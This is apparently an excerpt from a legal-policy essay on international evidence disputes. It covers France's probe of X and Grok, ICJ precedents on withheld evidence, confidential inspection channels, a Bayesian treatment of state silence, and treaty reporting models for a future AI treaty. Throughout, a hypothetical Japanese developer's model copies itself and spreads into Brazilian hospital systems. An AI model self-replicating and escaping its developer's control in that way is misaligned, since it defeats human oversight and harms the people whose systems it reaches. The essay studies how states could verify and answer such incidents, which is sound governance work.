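In 2026, France itself received such a refusal in a case partly about an AI system. Paris prosecutors were investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X and Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI built and made available on X.

The case began when the cybercrime section received reports on 12 January 2025 from a member of parliament and a senior public official about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference (Paris prosecutor's office, 2025). Prosecutors brought in the gendarmerie on 9 July. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that X denied the allegations and said it had not met the investigators' demands, which X said included access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts.

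That November, the prosecutors began investigating French-language posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In January 2026, they expanded the investigation to include fake sexual images of real people that Grok had generated at users' request. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, according to *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026).

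In March, French prosecutors also alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. They suspected that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, according to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026).

The Justice Department's refusal became public on 18 April, when the Wall Street Journal reported on a two-page letter from the department's Office of International Affairs. *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X* (Sultan, 2026) dates the letter to Friday, 17 April. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* gives the 18th, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. The letter, sent to France's justice ministry, rejected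 multiple requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and other executives. Neither Sultan nor Brussels Signal gives the number of requests or their dates.

According to the letter, the case was politically charged and France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the US First Amendment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). The ministry may not have passed it on to them. There is little reason to doubt the refusal, since an xAI official thanked the Justice Department for rejecting the French effort.

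Musk and Yaccarino did not attend on 20 April. On 6 May, the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine suspected offences:

- complicity in possessing sexual images of children and in distributing them as part of an organised group
- collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means
- processing personal data without adequate security
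- extracting data fraudulently from a computer system, as part of an organised group
- violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence
- falsifying the operation of a computer system, as part of an organised group
- distributing AI-generated sexual content that depicts people without their consent
- running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as part of an organised group
- denying crimes against humanity, with the help of Grok.

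The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If those summoned failed to appear, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling in late August, in a book due out on 2 September, for Musk to be put under formal investigation. The judges do not appear to have announced a decision since.

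### What the American refusal shows

The United States' refusal to help France enforce French criminal law does not show that it breached a duty of due diligence. France does not appear to have accused the United States of failing to prevent harm, or to have asked for the results of any American investigation.

The treaty on criminal assistance that the United States and France signed in 1998 has an exception for essential interests like the one in *Djibouti v. France*. The United States could argue that refusing to help complies with the treaty because protecting free speech is an essential interest. That argument might not succeed for every French allegation. It is much stronger for political bias in an algorithm than for sexual images of real children, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Justice Department could have helped with some allegations and refused the rest, but in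 the published passages of its letter it attacks the investigation as a whole.

A court assessing whether the United States had exercised due diligence would also need to know what American authorities had done about Grok. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images in January 2026, and his actions count as those of the United States. A state can refuse to help a foreign prosecutor even while it seriously investigates a company, and sending the prosecutor every document requested does not by itself prevent further harm.

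The case is more useful as evidence of how a home state may behave when the company is important to it. The Justice Department treated the investigation as an attack on an American business, much as the company did. Uren (2026) argues in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that Musk has the backing of a government that shares his outlook. In September 2026, the United States also asked to intervene in support of X and Musk in a separate case before the EU's General Court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). X and Musk want the court to annul the European Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers access to data.

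Washington may not respond to every accusation about AI as it did in one dispute about a social media platform. Free speech is an unusually strong objection in American law, but officials could hardly raise it as forcefully over a model that breaks into hospital computers. The response would also depend on relations between the two governments. Still, an accusing state would be unwise to assume that an assistance treaty will get it evidence against a leading developer.

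France could at least search an office in Paris. If the Japanese developer had no staff or servers in Brazil, Brazilian prosecutors would have nothing comparable to search, so a Japanese refusal to share evidence would hurt their case much more.

### Documents for the International Court

If Brazil brought a case against Japan before the International Court of Justice, the judges could themselves call on the parties to produce any document or supply any explanation, even before the hearings began, under Article 49 of the Court's Statute. The Statute lists no exceptions for security or trade secrets, but the Court cannot seize documents. If a party refuses, the Court takes formal note of the refusal.

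In *Corfu Channel*, the Court asked Britain for naval orders about the warships' voyage, and Britain declined, citing naval secrecy. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia asked the Court to call for complete versions of the Serbian defence papers, and the Court chose not to. An accusing state can therefore ask the judges to use Article 49 but cannot require them to.

The power applies only to the parties in a case that the Court can hear. It strengthens the *Pulp Mills* duty to co-operate over evidence, but it would not help Brazil while the two governments were still exchanging letters.

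Brazil would normally receive any evidence Japan filed, because Article 43 of the Statute requires each side to get a copy of every document the other produces. This is fair to Brazil, which could otherwise lose because of evidence it had never seen. But the rule gives Japan a reason to withhold material it might have shown to the judges alone.

### Showing evidence without publishing it

Governments and courts can limit who reads a secret file in several ways, which differ in how much they let the accusing state check for itself.

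A written summary is the easiest thing for Japan to share. To be useful, it should identify the model version, list the tests and records officials examined, give the results, and describe the kind of material they left out. Brazil could compare the summary with its own evidence and see whether Japan had addressed each allegation. If a leaked report described nine successful attempts at self-copying and the summary mentioned none, Brazil would know to ask about them. But Brazil would have to trust that Japan had read the records properly and had not omitted an inconvenient one.

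A closed hearing gives Brazil much more access to the evidence. The International Court of Justice can exclude the public under Article 46 of its Statute while both governments remain in the room. Brazil's lawyers and scientists could read the logs, question the explanation and point out missing tests. Brazil would still have to trust that the file was complete, and Japan would run the risk that Brazil might pass the contents to Brazilian companies or intelligence services.

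World Trade Organization panels have reduced that second risk by letting only named people see confidential evidence. In the Airbus and Boeing subsidy disputes, those people could read the most sensitive business data only under strict security rules. A similar rule for AI could let three Brazilian specialists examine a developer's logs in a locked room without taking copies. Brazil's ministers would then depend on specialists who could tell them the conclusion but not all the reasons for it.

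A government may withhold information despite such rules. When Brazil challenged Canadian aircraft subsidies in the late 1990s, a panel adopted special procedures to protect business secrets, but Canada withheld some information because it considered them inadequate.

If Japan would not let any Brazilian see the file, both governments could agree on an expert to inspect it. The arbitrators in *Guyana v. Suriname*, a maritime boundary dispute decided in 2007, used an independent expert, Hans van Houtte, to deal with disagreements over archive documents. He could review a document and any proposal to remove or black out parts of it, so the government that wanted to keep a passage secret did not make the final decision.

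An AI expert could test the model stored in Tokyo as well as read documents. The two governments could agree on a set of tests, and the expert could run them and report only whether the model copied itself, how often and under what conditions. Brazil could check the test design and the expert's qualifications, and suggest further tests if the results were unclear. But it could not repeat the tests itself, so it would have to trust the expert's competence and honesty.

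Brazil would also need to know that the expert had received the right model. When Brazil first complained, Japan could have the developer calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Japan could send Brazil the fingerprint without revealing the model, and the expert could later recalculate it to confirm that nobody had changed the file since. This would not prove that the developer had chosen the right version, so the expert would also have to compare the file with training records and the Icelandic data centre's logs.

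Third-party confirmation is quicker because it can come from an organisation that already knows the developer's systems. An evaluator such as METR, or a regulator in another country, might confirm that it had read the Japanese report and that the public summary was accurate. Brazil could check the organisation's funding, its contracts with the developer and how much access it had, but would have to take nearly everything else on trust, including whether the organisation had asked the right questions. An evaluator that the developer chose and could stop working with is also less reassuring than an expert both governments appointed.

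The best way to share secret material depends partly on why it is secret. Limiting access to named readers may be enough to protect a commercial training method. If the file contains instructions for building a dangerous model, even a few foreign readers may be too many, and it is safer to have an agreed expert report only the test results. Intelligence sources are harder to protect because the expert's questions could reveal them, so Japan might have to withhold that part of the file and disclose the technical results separately.

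Japan would need to agree to most of these arrangements, unless a treaty or a court with jurisdiction required them. But their existence weakens a blanket claim of secrecy. Article 14's standard of "as much information as possible" has to include what Japan can safely show to an expert, even if it is unwilling to send the same information to Brazil.

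## What a tribunal may conclude when a state withholds evidence

If Japan refused all of these arrangements, the court would still have to decide the case, and Brazil would carry the burden of proof. Brazil would probably ask the judges for an adverse inference, a conclusion that the withheld evidence would have hurt Japan's case. The Statute of the International Court of Justice does not specify when judges should draw one. The law comes from a small number of cases, and judges have mostly been cautious about drawing such inferences.

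### How the Court worked out what Albania knew

Britain won the Corfu Channel case by arguing that nobody could have laid the mines there without Albania's knowledge, although it never proved who had laid them.

The International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not shift the burden of proof, but does affect what kind of evidence an accuser may use. A victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence has special weight when a series of linked facts leads to a single conclusion. This does not lower the standard of proof, because the evidence must still leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

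Some of the evidence showed that Albania had watched the channel closely since May 1946, when one of its coastal batteries fired towards two British cruisers. An Albanian officer, Captain Ali Shtino, testified that shortly before the explosions he had received an order for lookouts to report every movement to him. Both governments agreed that the mines were recent, so somebody must have laid them while Albania was watching.

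After Britain found the minefield, Albania sent two telegrams to the United Nations. It protested about British ships in its waters but not about the mines, although anyone who laid them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also did not warn shipping or open an investigation. The International Court of Justice said this attitude "could be explained" if Albania knew about the mines and wanted the circumstances kept secret. The Court's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, uses the stronger wording "could only be explained". The word "only" matters because a fact with several possible explanations is much weaker proof.

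The other evidence concerned what Albanian lookouts could have seen or heard. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949, two of the experts tested visibility from a monastery where Albania said it had a lookout post. On a moonless night, observers there heard the motor of a blacked-out ship 1,800 metres away and also saw the ship. The experts concluded that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if they kept a normal watch with binoculars in ordinary weather.

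Five judges voted against holding Albania responsible. The Soviet judge, Krylov (1949), wrote in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* that "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". He pointed out that the experts had known when the test ship was coming, and that the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery. He also thought it unfair to read so much into the diplomatic mistakes of a new and inexperienced government. Judge Milovan Zoričić added that the Court did not know the date of the minelaying or the weather that night.

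The objection about the weather is serious because the Court had set itself a strict standard. The best reply is that the two sets of facts supported each other. Even if fog kept the lookouts from seeing anything, it would not explain why Albania failed to protest once it knew that somebody had mined its waters.

The Court also inferred less than Britain had wanted. It concluded that Albania knew about the mines, but did not find that Albania had laid them or helped anyone else lay them. Albania's lawyer had already conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships. A lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned them.

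Brazil could use circumstantial evidence to show what Japanese officials knew. Suppose the developer's jobs in the Icelandic data centre stopped abruptly one night, regulators visited its Tokyo office the next morning, and the ministry then classified all its correspondence with the company. Together, these facts would suggest that officials had learned of a serious problem. They would be much weaker evidence that the problem was self-copying, because a security breach or a leak of personal data could explain them just as well.

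Japan could also object that a training run is much harder to observe than a ship close to shore. The objection would be reasonable unless Japanese officials had monitored the developer or received a warning, such as a detailed complaint from Brazil.

### Evidence the accuser takes for itself

Britain had obtained some of its best evidence by sweeping the channel against Albania's wishes. It said it had to secure the mines before whoever laid them, or the Albanian authorities, could remove them.

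The International Court of Justice unanimously held that Britain's operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. It rejected any right to enter another state's territory to collect evidence for a court, partly because only the most powerful states could use it. But the court treated Albania's complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, and its only remedy for Albania was a declaration that Britain had broken the law. When the court found against Albania, it also relied on the mines Britain had recovered.

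If Brazilian intelligence officers broke into the developer's Tokyo office and copied its test logs, Japan would have a strong claim of its own against Brazil, even if it had ignored Brazil's letters. The judges might still take the logs into account. Japan's claim would be less certain if the officers copied the files remotely, because states disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty.

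### Three refusals and one that backfired

In the same case, Britain withheld the naval orders, known as XCU, for the voyage, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The orders mattered because Albania claimed that the warships had been spying on its coast when they hit the mines.

The International Court of Justice said it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". Other evidence showed that the ships had sailed in line, with their guns in the normal peacetime position, and that none of them opened fire after the explosions. The Court decided that the voyage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. Krylov disagreed, but he too relied mainly on the ships' conduct, including their crews' notes on Albanian defences, rather than on the refusal.

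In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia left a much more important gap in the evidence by refusing to supply the full minutes of its defence council. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court declined to request the blacked-out passages, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, gave the same explanation in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* The Court said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions, but it does not appear to have drawn any.

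*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) called the Court's reasoning "worse than its failure to act" and argued that the blacked-out passages would probably have clarified Serbia's intent and its link to the killings. In his view, the Court should have ordered Serbia to produce them and, if Serbia still refused, shifted the burden of proof or allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inferences, as in *Corfu Channel*.

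Al-Khasawneh's criticism is persuasive because a state can have a lot of evidence and still lack evidence on the disputed point. Bosnia had plenty of proof of the killings, but its claim that Serbia was complicit failed largely because it could not conclusively show that the authorities in Belgrade had known of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. Minutes of a defence council might well have helped Bosnia show this.

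Serbia's motive may have mattered too. memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* reproduces a press article in which lawyers recall that Serbian officials, when handing the minutes to the UN tribunal, openly wanted passages removed to protect Serbia's case at the International Court of Justice, although they also cited national security. If the lawyers are right, an adverse inference would have been reasonable. The judges would still have had to decide what to infer, because a blacked-out page could have contained an order, a warning or something unrelated to Srebrenica.

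In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil challenged Canadian subsidies for regional jets at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO panel directly asked Canada for details of the financing for a sale to an American airline, Atlantic Southeast Airlines. The panel had clear authority to ask, but Canada refused, arguing that it did not have to answer until Brazil had established a basic case.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, rejected that argument. A panel may ask for information at any stage, and the government concerned has a legal duty to answer promptly and fully. If it refuses, the panel may draw an inference from all the facts, including the refusal. The Appellate Body added that the inference has to be a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, not a punishment for failing to co-operate.

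Brazil still lost on that sale because the panel had decided there was too little other evidence to support the inference Brazil wanted. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" that the missing information would have hurt Canada's case, but it let the decision stand because the panel had acted within its discretion. Brazil later brought another case, and in 2002 a panel found that some Canadian financing for regional jets was an illegal export subsidy.

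None of these three governments lost its case because it had withheld evidence. Russia came much closer to losing for that reason in *Georgia v. Russia (I)* (2014), before the European Court of Human Rights. It refused to produce two circulars, saying they were state secrets. According to Georgia, the circulars had ordered officials to expel Georgians. The court held that Russia had breached its duty to co-operate, and found a strong presumption that Georgia had described the circulars correctly.

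Georgia had other evidence, including police documents that referred to the circulars. The judges also noted that they could have kept the circulars from the public, so secrecy did not justify withholding them completely. Brazil would do best to take a similar approach by asking the court to request a specific document, offering a safe way to read it, and presenting independent evidence of its contents.

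### What silence is worth

A simple calculation shows why a safe way to read the document matters so much. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that, before Japan responds, the evidence suggests a 20 per cent chance that its developer has crossed the red line. The method for updating that estimate is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the accusation is true divided by the chance that it is false, here 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio compares how often each kind of state would stay silent. In this example, a violator (a state whose developer has crossed the line) stays silent 90 per cent of the time, and a compliant but secretive state stays silent 60 per cent of the time to protect trade secrets and intelligence.

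The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 per cent. Japan's silence is therefore very weak evidence against it, because most innocent states would also have stayed silent.

Now suppose that states can show their evidence to an expert they trust to keep it secret, and only 10 per cent of compliant states still refuse. The likelihood ratio rises to 9, the odds of a violation to 2.25 and the probability to about 69 per cent. Refusing is much stronger evidence of a violation than before because fewer compliant states refuse, even though violators refuse as often as before.

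In a group of 100 accused states, 20 would be violators. In the last row of the table, most violators submit incomplete or altered files through the confidential channel, and only 30 per cent stay silent.

| Situation | Silent violators, out of 20 | Silent compliant states, out of 80 | Chance that a silent state is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted channel | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Trusted channel | 18 | 8 | 69% |
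| Trusted channel, but most violators submit misleading files | 6 | 8 | 43% |

The channel helps innocent states most directly, by reducing the number that stay silent and remain under suspicion from 48 to eight. A home state with nothing to hide therefore has a good reason to support such a channel, even if it generally dislikes disclosure.

The last row shows why the expert has to check that the files are genuine and complete. If violators can easily deceive the expert, silence becomes weaker evidence and a co-operative answer is less reassuring. Innocent states also have to trust the channel. If they expect the expert to leak their files, many will still refuse, and the likelihood ratio will stay close to 1.5.

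Neither a 27 nor a 69 per cent chance of guilt would be enough to prove a grave charge. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. Even with the trusted channel, a court that condemned all 26 silent states in the example would condemn eight innocent ones.

The Court has never expressed its standard of proof as a percentage. If it were 95 per cent, silence alone would meet it only if violators were 76 times as likely as compliant states to stay silent. If violators stayed silent 90 per cent of the time, only about one compliant state in 85 could do the same. That is hard to imagine, because states have many ordinary reasons for secrecy.

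Silence can still contribute to a strong case. For example, Brazil might also have test results that were ten times as likely if the developer had crossed the line as if it had not. Together with silence despite a trusted channel, these results would raise the probability that it had to about 96 per cent, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's failures to protest, warn and investigate might all have resulted from the same inexperience, in which case counting each one separately would have overstated the strength of the case.

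The starting probability matters just as much. If Brazil had only a rumour and the starting probability was 5 per cent, silence when a trusted channel was available would raise it to only about 32 per cent. An accuser therefore cannot make up for a weak accusation by demanding an answer and pointing to the silence.

### When the state has to show its own work

Judges can expect more evidence from a government when the dispute is about what its own officials did. In *Diallo* (2010), Guinea complained about the treatment of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and then expelled in 1996. One of its complaints was that nobody had told him of his right to contact the Guinean consulate. The Congolese government replied that officials had told him orally, but it produced no evidence of this.

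The International Court of Justice found for Guinea on that point. It said the usual rule on the burden of proof is not absolute, because a person generally cannot prove that an authority failed to do something, while the authority can usually produce documents to show that it did. But a missing document does not always prove a breach, because some official steps are not normally recorded in writing and records may disappear over time. The Court also rejected Guinea's claim that Diallo had been mistreated in detention, because Guinea had not proved it.

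In an AI case, this reasoning would support Brazil's complaint that Japan had failed to investigate. Opening a file, questioning a developer and ordering it to preserve its logs all normally leave written records. If Japan said it had done these things but could not produce even one dated letter, a court could reasonably doubt the claim. Trade secrecy would be a poor excuse, because Japan could black out the technical details and still show that the letters existed.

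*Diallo* was about a government's treatment of a person in its custody, and the Court said that the burden of proof depends on the subject and nature of each dispute. Japan could argue that supervising a company is different, but the reason for the rule applies in both cases, since only the government's own files show what its officials did. *Diallo* would not help Brazil prove what the model had done.

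### Responsibility without proof about the model

Brazil's best claim is therefore often that Japan failed to investigate or supervise the developer. If that duty were worded like the one Russia breached in Ukraine's case against it, Brazil would not have to prove that the developer crossed the red line.

Claims about a state's own failure may also be somewhat easier to prove. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice had to be fully convinced that genocide had occurred and was attributable to Serbia. It required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. On prevention, Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had the means to try to stop the killings and manifestly did not use them, not that Serbia could definitely have stopped them. Failing to answer letters about an AI model is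 a less serious charge than any of these, so a court might accept less certainty, although none has ruled on this.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that breaches a duty must still perform it. Japan would have to open the investigation it had refused, as long as the duty still applied, and might have to promise not to ignore such complaints again. Compliance can take years. In 2007, the Court held that Serbia still had to transfer General Ratko Mladić, accused of genocide at Srebrenica, to the UN tribunal. Serbia did not arrest him until 2011.

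Compensation is harder to get because Brazil would have to show that Japan's failure had caused its loss. Bosnia could not show this about Srebrenica, so the International Court of Justice awarded it no compensation. In *Corfu Channel*, the causal link was much clearer because the British ships were heading towards the mines and Albania had time to warn them. The Court awarded Britain £843,947 in December 1949, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

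Brazil would normally complain after the training run, so Japan's failure to investigate could not have caused the run, though it might have caused later damage. If Brazil warned Japan in March and the model spread to Brazilian hospitals in June, Brazil could argue that a prompt investigation would have led Japan to shut the model down in April. Brazil would need to show that Japan had the power to do so and that the shutdown would have worked.

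In *Armed Activities* (2022), the Court eased this problem for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed in its duty of vigilance there, so the Court required Uganda to prove that particular injuries did not result from that failure. Brazil could argue that Japan should likewise have to disprove causation when it has failed to supervise a developer and holds all the records. But that argument might well fail, because an occupying army has much more control over a territory than a regulator normally has over a company.

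Without proof of causation, Brazil would probably receive only a declaration that Japan had broken the law, and no money to repair a hospital's computers. The declaration would at least settle that Japan had a duty to investigate, which Japan might otherwise deny again in the next dispute.

Brazil might do better to request an urgent order at the start of the case. The Court can issue such an order before its final decision on jurisdiction, as long as jurisdiction appears likely. In 2020, in The Gambia's case over the treatment of the Rohingya, it ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and prevent its destruction. A similar order could require Japan to make the developer keep its logs and the relevant version of the model. These orders are binding, so Japan would commit a separate breach if it let the developer delete the files. Brazil would probably not receive much money for that breach,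 since the Court refused Bosnia even symbolic compensation for Serbia's failure to obey its 1993 orders.

If no court has jurisdiction, the International Law Commission's articles allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which means temporarily not performing an obligation it owes the other state in order to press that state to comply. The response must be proportionate and must not involve force. But if Brazil suspended a technology agreement with Japan because it inferred from Japan's silence that the developer had crossed the red line, and the inference was wrong, Brazil would itself be in breach. Suspending the agreement over Japan's failure to investigate would be safer, provided that Japan owed Brazil an investigation, because Brazil could prove that Japan had not answered its letters.

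## How a treaty could write the duty down

If Brazil and Japan had both joined a treaty that required investigations, Brazil would not have to argue about whether Japan owed it one. No such treaty exists for AI, but states already report every year to international bodies on private companies in two industries that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, even when no one has accused a company.

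### Private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, controls many chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses, so its rules cover much of private industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states comply.

Under Article VI, each party must ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, serve only permitted purposes. It must also open certain plants to inspectors, whoever owns them. Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties. Under an AI treaty that copied both articles, Japan would be in breach if its officials had no power to get inspectors into a developer's offices.

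Article VII requires a state to extend its criminal law to its citizens' conduct abroad, but not to its companies' conduct there. An AI treaty with this wording would require Japan to make it a crime for a Japanese engineer to train a forbidden model in Iceland, but would let Japan leave a Japanese company's conduct there to Icelandic law. The drafters would do better to cover companies as well.

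The convention's second list contains chemicals that have some industrial uses but could also help make weapons. A state must declare any plant that made, processed or consumed more than a set amount of one of these chemicals in the past three years, or expects to do so next year. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The state must also declare each year's planned activities before the year begins, and any activity added later at least five days before it starts.

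For chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, the state gives each site's output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An AI treaty could also use ranges for the computing power in a training run, so that the declaration would show the run's rough scale without giving competitors an exact figure.

Other parties can ask the OPCW for a list of the declared sites with their owners, addresses and main activities, but not their production capacity or current quantities. The OPCW can inspect the larger sites to check the declarations. For sites that handle chemicals on the treaty's second list, it gives the state at least 48 hours' notice and must choose sites so that nobody can predict exactly when a site will be inspected.

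A quantity is a less reliable trigger for AI than for chemicals. A kilogram of a toxic chemical stays equally dangerous from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. States would have to revise a computing threshold often, or add a second trigger based on what a model can do.

### Private nuclear research

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that supplements a country's ordinary nuclear safeguards, is closer to what an AI treaty would need because it covers research as well as materials. It can apply to a laboratory that holds no uranium. States report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains what they must report.

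Article 2 treats government and private research differently. A state must provide information about relevant research that it funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions. It must make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about other research, but only if that research concerns enriching uranium, reprocessing nuclear fuel or processing certain radioactive waste. Basic science is exempt.

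The information is fairly general. A sample IAEA entry describes a fictional company that develops lasers for enriching uranium. It gives the company's address, the project's number and purpose, and the date a feasibility assessment should end, but nothing about how the lasers work. A similar entry for AI could state that a Tokyo company was studying how models operate across many computers, without revealing its methods. States also have to name any foreign partner in the research, so a declaration by Iceland could alert an international body to work that Japan had left out.

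According to the IAEA, states do not have to provide information that "may not be within their reach". This is sensible when a government could not have known about a small private project. But a government that never passed a reporting law could argue that all private research was out of its reach. An AI treaty could rule out this argument by defining reasonable effort to include having and using a legal power to demand the information.

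The table compares these reporting duties with the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for one state to question another.

| Duty | Trigger | Information owed | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, second list | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne at a site, depending on the chemical | Owner, address, activities, capacity, quantities and purposes | 90 days after the year ends; plans 60 days before the year begins | OPCW |
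| Chemicals, third list | Production of more than 30 tonnes at a site in a year | Owner, address, activities, range of output and purposes | Same | OPCW |
| Private nuclear research | Work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste, without nuclear material | Organisation, address, project description, aims and progress | 180 days after the protocol takes effect for the state, then 15 May each year | IAEA |
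| Answering a doubt about chemical weapons | A request from another party | Enough to answer the doubt, with an explanation | 10 days | The requesting state, or the OPCW's Executive Council if the request came through it |

The last row is closest to what Brazil wants. The ten-day reply must explain how the information resolves the doubt, so Japan could not just deny the accusation or send unrelated documents. The IAEA can also ask follow-up questions about a declaration. The protocol sets no deadline for the answers, but the agency indicates how urgent each request is.

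### Illegal factories and the ozone layer

Declarations help little when a company hides what it is doing, as some Chinese factories did with CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires governments to report their countries' production of such gases. According to those reports, CFC-11 production had ended worldwide by the start of 2010.

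Air measurements did not match the reports. In 2018, a research team announced that emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A later study traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's permission.

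A second warning came from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. EIA's *Exposé of illegal CFC-11 in China tops Montreal Protocol agenda in Vienna* describes its finding that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 illegally on a large scale. The finding pointed to a specific industry in the region that atmospheric data had already indicated. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that the parties were not ready to punish anyone without independent verification of the group's findings.

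Later in 2018, the parties asked every member to ensure that the ban was working and to report any possible breach that could explain the emissions. UNEP's *Decision XXX/3* does not single out China, which may have made it easier for China to accept. The review of the emissions also involved the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for safer chemicals. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that this could make financial penalties possible.

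UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces the Chinese government's own account of its investigation. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11 illegally. In the summer of 2019, they inspected another 656 companies and tested products from 322.

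The authorities also found three illegal factories, one behind a seafood workshop. Two of the factories held a total of about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept supervisors at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. A group of manufacturers offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

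The 43 tonnes that the inspectors found could not account for the emissions. Eastern China had been releasing roughly 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, so the find was less than 1 per cent of one year's increase. The University of Bristol also noted that the amounts found in factory inspections were very small compared with those inferred from the atmosphere. This does not prove that the inspections were a sham, because a factory can make far more in a year than it has in stock on the day of a raid. But the other parties could not have known from the government's report alone whether the inspectors had found most of the production.

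They could check by measuring the air again. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives estimates in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (2014–2018 globally, 2014–2017 in eastern China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

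Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The measurements are good evidence that illegal production there dropped sharply, but weaker evidence that the inspections caused the drop. Measurements of related gases suggest that production fell during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the first raids in July 2018.

The scientists could not identify where the remaining global emissions came from, because the monitoring network has gaps. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which can be used to make CFC-11. The gas also has legal industrial uses, so the figure does not show that anyone had started making CFC-11 again.

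### An outside signal for AI

The monitoring stations worked because the gas crossed the border whether or not China co-operated, and because scientists could measure it again after the government had acted. An AI treaty would benefit from a signal with both properties, but no single signal would suit every red line.

The nearest equivalent for a limit on the size of training runs is probably data on chips and electricity. Chipmakers know how many AI chips they have sold and to whom. Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment, and power companies know how much electricity a site uses. If Japan reported that a developer had stopped a forbidden run in Iceland, other governments could check whether the site's power use had fallen. But they would not know what had been running there, and the developer might have moved the work elsewhere.

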